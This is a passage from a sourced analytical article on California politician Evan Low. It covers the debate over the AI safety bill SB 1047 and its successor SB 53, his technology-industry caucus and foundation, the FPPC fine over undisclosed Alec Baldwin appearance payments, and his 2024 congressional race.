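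A national law would have been better than a state one, and Wiener said he would support one. But Congress had not passed such a law, so the realistic alternative to SB 1047 in 2024 was to keep relying on voluntary commitments. The objection about downloads is more serious, because the bill could not have stopped a foreign laboratory with no business in California from putting a model online. It would have covered the large American developers, since it applied to any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based.

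### Small developers and open models

Supporters regularly pointed out that no startup was spending $100 million to train a model. Lofgren objected to the bill's indirect effects. Many small companies build their products on open models, which larger companies release for anyone to download and modify. She expected developers to stop releasing these models if they could be liable for what strangers did with them. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher, made a related argument about universities. In a passage quoted by CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, she asked how they could train the next generation of researchers without access to models and data.

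Part of this criticism rested on a misreading of the shutdown requirement, which covered only models the developer controlled, not copies other people had downloaded. Lofgren wrote that developers would need "kill switches" to turn off a model at any time, and that no entrepreneur would build on a model that could vanish.

The supporters had a weaker answer on liability. Gandhi said responsibility passed to anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning an open model. Under the bill's text, that person also had to use at least 3 × 10^25 operations, and few people who modify an open model would come near either figure. The original developer also had to test for the risks of cheaper modifications, including the removal of safeguards. Developers cannot take back a model they have released openly, so some would probably have decided it was safest not to release one. Withholding a model that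 could help someone make a weapon might have been right, but it would still have been a loss for the small companies and researchers who relied on open releases.

Lofgren and Eshoo also warned that if only a few large companies had to comply, those companies could shape the regulations to protect their own position. The bill barred members of the Board of Frontier Models from having a financial interest in a company it regulated, but reserved one seat for someone from the AI industry.

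Another concern was that companies would leave California. Wiener pointed out that people had wrongly predicted an exodus over the state's privacy law. Moving also would not have helped a company that still did business in California. These points do not fully answer Lofgren, who also worried that companies would stay but withhold their products. She cited Meta, which had recently decided not to release some of its AI systems in Europe because of the rules there.

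### The veto and SB 53

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, though he agreed with Wiener on some points. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that safety protocols "must be adopted." He rejected the view that the state had no role, and said a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing.

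He objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security." He also complained that it took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

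The first of these complaints is justified. The state agency could have lowered the computing threshold from 2027, but the bill would still have covered only models that cost more than $100 million, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous ones for less. Including cheaper models would have been the obvious remedy, but it would have burdened the smaller developers whom other opponents wanted to protect. The complaint about basic functions is less convincing, because the bill's safety duties concerned critical harms. A developer would not have had to run new tests each time a customer used its model to summarize an email.

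Lofgren praised the veto and repeated that the issue belonged at the federal level, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Newsom also asked a group of academics, including Li, to analyze the risks, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

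Wiener later introduced SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It had weaker requirements in the areas where SB 1047 had been most open to criticism. Amendments described in a California State Assembly committee analysis required developers only to disclose whether they could shut down their models, rather than to be able to do so. Further amendments required only large developers to write a safety framework and made the transparency report less demanding for companies with revenue under $500 million, according to a later Assembly analysis.

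SB 53 relies much more on disclosure than SB 1047 did, which suits a field without settled tests. A company can report what it did to check a model even if experts disagree about what it should have done, and those reports can supply some of the evidence that Lofgren and Newsom had found lacking. The revenue threshold also protects small developers more than SB 1047's training-cost threshold did, since a startup with rich investors might spend heavily on a model long before it had much income.

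Wiener largely prevailed on the other two disagreements. California legislated on catastrophic risk without waiting for Congress. SB 53 still applies to developers based partly on how much computing power they use, so Newsom signed a law with much the same focus on large models that he had criticized a year earlier. Low never voted on SB 53 because he had left the Assembly the previous December.

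## Low's ties to the technology industry: the caucus, its money, the 2024 race and later work

Low's vote against SB 1047 put him on the same side as much of the technology industry, which he had worked with closely since his first year in the Assembly. In 2015 he co-founded a caucus to promote the industry, and in 2017 he set up a nonprofit that took money from Apple, Facebook and AT&T. In 2025 he agreed to pay a $106,000 fine, mostly because the nonprofit had paid an actor to appear at his campaign fundraiser and he had not disclosed the payment.

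### The Tech Caucus

A caucus is a group of legislators with a shared interest. Unlike a committee, it has no power to stop a bill. Low and Ian Calderon, a Democrat from Whittier, announced the California Legislative Technology and Innovation Caucus in October 2015 and became its first co-chairs. The caucus had 11 members from both houses, according to Government Technology's *New Technology Caucus Shows Power of Industry, Young Lawmakers*. About a year later it had 30, a quarter of the Legislature, according to Government Technology's *Tech Caucus Looks Ahead to Legislature's 2017-18 Session*.

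CompTIA, a trade association for information technology companies, sponsored the caucus's first reception in Sacramento and let its members in free. In CompTIA's announcement, Low said the caucus would help legislators "continue to create policies that will foster the innovation" California was known for. Calderon put more weight on the public, saying he wanted to keep the technology economy strong while "maintaining the public's trust in the industry and protecting all Californians," according to KBHR (2016), a radio station in Big Bear.

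The mission statement on the caucus's website is closer to Low's version. The California Legislative Technology and Innovation Caucus (2024) commits itself to "learning about, protecting and promoting" the state's technology sector, and one of its goals is to keep high-tech businesses headquartered in California. It also promises to "engage on emerging policy issues," but its statement does not mention AI or regulation. The caucus did hold the AI briefing after which Low posted about agreement on the need for regulation, but it has no known record of taking a position on SB 1047 or any other AI bill.

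The caucus's members have not acted as a bloc on AI. Senator Ben Allen, who joined at the start, later became joint author of AB 302, the law on state inventories. Jacqui Irwin, now a co-chair, voted against SB 1047, as Low did. The other current co-chair, Patrick Ahrens, holds Low's old Assembly seat.

Low's best-known work for technology companies in those years concerned ride-hailing. Uber and Lyft had won a series of favorable laws with votes from Republicans and young, tech-friendly Democrats, and the Los Angeles Times' *Meet the man driving the future of Uber and Lyft* (2017) described Low as the leader of that coalition. State regulation spared the two companies the patchwork of local rules that taxis faced, but Low also wrote legislation to help taxis compete with them. Three technology trade groups, TechNet, CompTIA and the Internet Association, have each named him legislator of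 the year.

### The foundation and its donors

Low established the Foundation for California's Technology and Innovation Economy in 2017. Its stated purpose is to educate legislators about developments in the technology industry, according to Charity Navigator's *Foundation for Californias Technology and Innovation Economy*. Its main event was an annual policy summit where technology executives and lobbyists paid five-figure sums to mix privately with state officials, CalMatters reported.

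The foundation was closely tied to Low's public office. Gina Frisby was both his chief of staff and the foundation's treasurer. Danielle Sires worked for the Business and Professions Committee while Low chaired it and also led the foundation's fundraising as a contractor, according to the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Stipulation, Decision and Order* (2025), the settlement that ended the case against him. She was therefore raising money for a business-funded group while working for a committee that regulates businesses.

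Federal law does not require charities to name their donors. In California, however, an elected official who asks someone to give $5,000 or more to a charity or another organization must report the gift, known as a behested payment, within 30 days. Low reported $505,000 in behested payments to the foundation, but the rule does not cover money that people gave without his asking. In 2020, Local News Matters carried a CalMatters investigation that concluded the public could not find out who was paying for access to legislators at the foundation's events.

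Even the payments Low had to report often appeared late. The FPPC found 16 late reports from 2018 to 2020, covering $227,500. Five of the payments, worth $97,500, went to the technology foundation:

| Donor | Amount | Date of payment | Days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Manuel Band of Mission Indians | $5,000 | February 2018 | 65 |
| Cox Communications | $17,500 | March 2018 | 41 |
| Apple | $35,000 | November 2018 | 527 |
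| Facebook | $10,000 | April 2019 | 359 |
| AT&T | $30,000 | January 2020 | 86 |

The other 11 payments went to Equality California and to the California Legislative LGBT Foundation, of which Low was president. Low said the pandemic had delayed five of the reports, all for gifts to Equality California in early 2020. That is plausible for those five, which were at most eight days late, but the pandemic cannot explain why the Apple report, due in December 2018, was late. Low filed the Apple, Facebook and AT&T reports together on May 13, 2020, after investigators had contacted him.

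Investigators found no evidence that he had meant to hide these payments and treated the delays as negligence. Another legislator, Senator Bill Dodd, whose AI bill SB 896 Low later co-authored, paid $7,500 in 2023 over late reports on larger sums. FPPC auditors also checked whether the foundation had to name the donors behind any travel it paid for. The foundation fell below the threshold for filing, and the agency closed that matter in March 2025, according to *No Action Closure Letter* (Brereton, 2025).

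### The payments to Alec Baldwin

The FPPC opened its investigation into the late reports in 2020, on the day CalMatters published an article about Low and the foundation. During the investigation, it found something more serious.

In October 2019, Sires asked Creative Artists Agency, which represented the actor Alec Baldwin, about hiring a celebrity for the foundation's next summit. Baldwin was then playing Donald Trump on *Saturday Night Live*. The two sides agreed on $220,000 plus travel for two appearances on February 7, 2020. Baldwin would speak at the summit in Cupertino and then attend Low's Lunar New Year party in San José, a fundraiser for Low's re-election.

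Sires then asked whether the party could go in a separate contract "stating that option is voluntary." The puzzled agency replied that the appearance was not voluntary, since Baldwin would collect his full fee even if he stayed away. The parties signed two contracts anyway, and Frisby's signature is on both. The first required Baldwin to appear at both events for $220,000. The second covered the same events but listed the fee as "Voluntary Appearance."

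Including travel, the foundation paid about $227,049. Baldwin had divided his time evenly, so Low's campaign committee owed the foundation half, or $113,524.50. The committee did not report the debt, and voters in the March 2020 primary had no way of knowing about it. The committee closed at the end of 2020 without repaying the foundation, although it had enough money to move about $2.5 million to Low's next campaign.

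Low told investigators in April 2023 that Baldwin had come of his "own accord" and denied playing any part in the booking. After the FPPC formally accused him in January 2025, he admitted that he had known about the spending and failed to disclose it. CalMatters and The Advocate's *Out former California lawmaker pays $106k fine for hiding payment* both reported this as an admission that he had tried to conceal the payments. In the settlement, however, it was investigators who wrote that the emails and contracts showed an intent to conceal. Low maintained that he had believed in good faith that the appearance was voluntary, and that his campaign had always intended to pay its share. But he signed the settlement, in which the agency's lawyers wrote that the violations "appear to be deliberate," and his campaign shut down before paying its share, which casts doubt on his claim that it intended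 to pay.

The settlement lists 23 counts, not the 18 that CalMatters reported. Twenty concern Baldwin and include false campaign statements, missing records and the improper closing of the committee. Each carried the maximum penalty of $5,000, for a total of $100,000. The other three were for disclosing behested payments late, meaning money that companies and groups gave at Low's request. These cost $2,000 each, for a total of $6,000.

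The commission approved the settlement on April 10, 2025. Angela Brereton, its assistant chief of enforcement, called the conduct "egregious" and noted that it had gone unreported for five years, according to CapRadio (2025). Low told The Advocate he was pleased that the commission had "concluded an overdue process." He did not apologize in that statement or discuss what he had done.

Low repaid the foundation in March 2025 from a new campaign committee for the 2030 state controller race, Hase reports in *Ex-California Asemblyman Evan Low fined $106,000 for campaign finance violations*. Sean McMorris of California Common Cause thought the fine was appropriate but told Hase that politicians should not be able to pay such fines with donors' money, which state law allows.

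### The 2024 congressional race

While that investigation was still open, Low ran for the congressional seat that Anna Eshoo was giving up. In California, the top two candidates in a primary normally advance to the general election, whatever their party. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat and former mayor of San José, came first in the March 2024 primary. Low and Joe Simitian, a Santa Clara County supervisor, tied for second with 30,249 votes each, so all three were due to appear on the November ballot.

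Two residents then requested a recount. One had been finance director for an earlier Liccardo campaign, but Liccardo denied any part in the request. Low opposed the recount, and his campaign called it "nothing more than a dirty trick," KQED reported. A three-way race might well have suited him better than facing Liccardo alone. The recount put Low five votes ahead of Simitian, who was eliminated.

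A super PAC called Count the Vote paid for the recount. Super PACs can raise unlimited sums but may not coordinate their spending with a candidate. Count the Vote had raised $271,500 by the end of June, mainly from technology executives and business leaders, according to San José Spotlight. Chris Larsen, co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, had endorsed Liccardo and gave $100,000. Daniel Warmenhoven, a former chief executive of the data storage company NetApp, also contributed. Another $102,000 came from Neighbors for Results, a super PAC supporting Liccardo. Its largest donor was Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, who had given $2 million by September, San José Spotlight reported. Warmenhoven gave Neighbors for Results $50,000.

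ProPublica's *California’s 16th District House Race* lists outside spending on Low's behalf by a nurses' union, several LGBTQ groups and a committee called Inclusion PAC. By mid-October, outside groups had spent $2.1 million for Low in the general election and $1.9 million for Liccardo, according to KQED's *Sam Liccardo Defeats Evan Low in Contentious South Bay Race for Congress* (2024). Liccardo's campaign had spent $4.7 million, compared with $2.6 million by Low's.

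The technology executives who stand out in these records therefore backed Liccardo, which counts against seeing Low as the industry's candidate. But a few large gifts to super PACs are weak evidence of what the industry as a whole preferred. They don't include donations made directly to the two campaigns, and Larsen and Warmenhoven gave as individuals.

AI does not seem to have been a major issue in the race. KQED found few differences between the two candidates' platforms, and none of those it described involved AI. Low disagreed with Congress's decision to force TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, while Liccardo supported it. San José Spotlight (2024) reported that their October debate was mostly about climate, public safety, housing and each other's ethics. Voters had few grounds for choosing between them on technology policy, even in a district full of people who work in the industry.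 Liccardo won with 58.2 percent of the vote to Low's 41.8.

### The complaint about state campaign money

Part of the ethics dispute concerned television advertisements that Low's state campaign committee paid for in the fall of 2024, when he was running for Congress rather than the Assembly. The advertisements praised his record in the Legislature. In October, Defend the Vote, a voting rights group, complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Its founder, Lemek, asked the agency to investigate Low and his state and federal committees (*Complaint*, 2024). A week later, according to San Jose Inside's *Defend the Vote Adds More Beef to its FEC Complaint*, the group added more than $500,000 in spending to its allegations, bringing the disputed total to nearly $600,000.

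Candidates for Congress cannot spend a state committee's money on their race unless they follow federal regulations, according to the Mountain View Voice's *Silicon Valley lawmaker faces second federal elections complaint*. California allows larger donations than federal law does and lets companies give directly. If the complaint was right, money raised under those looser rules helped pay for a federal campaign.

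Low's campaign called the complaint "false and meritless." It said that the advertisements concerned his work in the Assembly and that state law let him spend campaign money on the duties of his office, as San José Spotlight's *Silicon Valley lawmaker faces second federal elections complaint* reported. It also pointed out that the complaint came from Liccardo's supporters. Defend the Vote had endorsed Liccardo and given him $2,500. The group's best argument was that the advertisements ran outside Low's Assembly district, where he had little reason to report on his work unless he was seeking votes for another office.

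The FEC has not published a decision on the complaint. Defend the Vote said it was still pending shortly before the state fine in April 2025, according to San José Spotlight. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) reported that by October 2026 the FEC had only two members left and could not enforce the law. The agency voted 4–0 to dismiss a different complaint against Low, in which Ann Ravel, a former FEC chair, accused his campaign of using a nonprofit's email list. Federal Election Commission's *MUR #8306* cites the agency's priorities and resources as the reason, so the dismissal did not clear him on the facts.

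### Did industry support shape his record?

One reading of Low's career is that technology companies paid for an ally in the Legislature. The foundation is the main evidence. Companies gave it money at his request and paid to meet his colleagues at its summits. It also covered a six-figure campaign expense that he did not repay for five years. McMorris told CapRadio that politicians use behested payments to "shake down special interests" with business before them. Low also voted against SB 1047, as many in the industry wanted.

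The other reading is that Low already believed in the industry and represented a place that depended on it. The order of events partly supports this. He co-founded the caucus two years before the foundation existed, and his public optimism about technology also predates the foundation. Companies tend to give to legislators who already agree with them, so a list of donors would look much the same under either reading.

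Low's votes are more useful for judging whether donors influenced him, but the evidence is mixed. Facebook gave the foundation $10,000 in 2019. Five years later, Low voted twice for AB 2655, which would have made large social media platforms block or label election deepfakes. He could have missed those votes if he had wanted to please donors. On SB 1047, the winning side included one donor, CalChamber, which published criticism of the bill in 2024. CalChamber had given $15,000 to the Legislative LGBT Foundation at Low's request, but that was in 2018, long before the bill was written, and the cause was unrelated to AI. Low's district doesn't explain his vote on SB 1047 either, since other Silicon Valley Democrats supported the bill.

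Better evidence that companies bought Low's vote would be a position he changed after a payment, or a message linking money to a bill. The FPPC obtained emails about the Baldwin contracts and did not charge him with anything of that kind, but it was investigating disclosure, not bribery. The list of donors is also incomplete, since the late reports account for less than a fifth of the $505,000 that Low said he had raised for the foundation. It is reasonable to conclude from the public record that companies bought access to Low and his colleagues, and that he hid a benefit to his own campaign. There is no good evidence that they bought a vote, and his early enthusiasm for the industry makes it less likely that they needed to.

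### The Victory Fund

Low became president and chief executive of the LGBTQ+ Victory Fund in early March 2025, a few weeks before the FPPC announced the settlement. The fund is a federal political action committee that trains LGBTQ candidates and helps pay for their campaigns. Low told Cannestra, a reporter for San José Spotlight, that he works with the candidates, introduces them to one another and builds support for the organization. He had known the group since his first successful run for Campbell's city council in 2006, and it spent about $10,250 supporting his bid for Congress.

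The Victory Fund's website still listed Low as president in August 2026, and his biography there does not mention technology. As of December 2026, there is no confirmed record of him holding a role in an industry-backed AI group.
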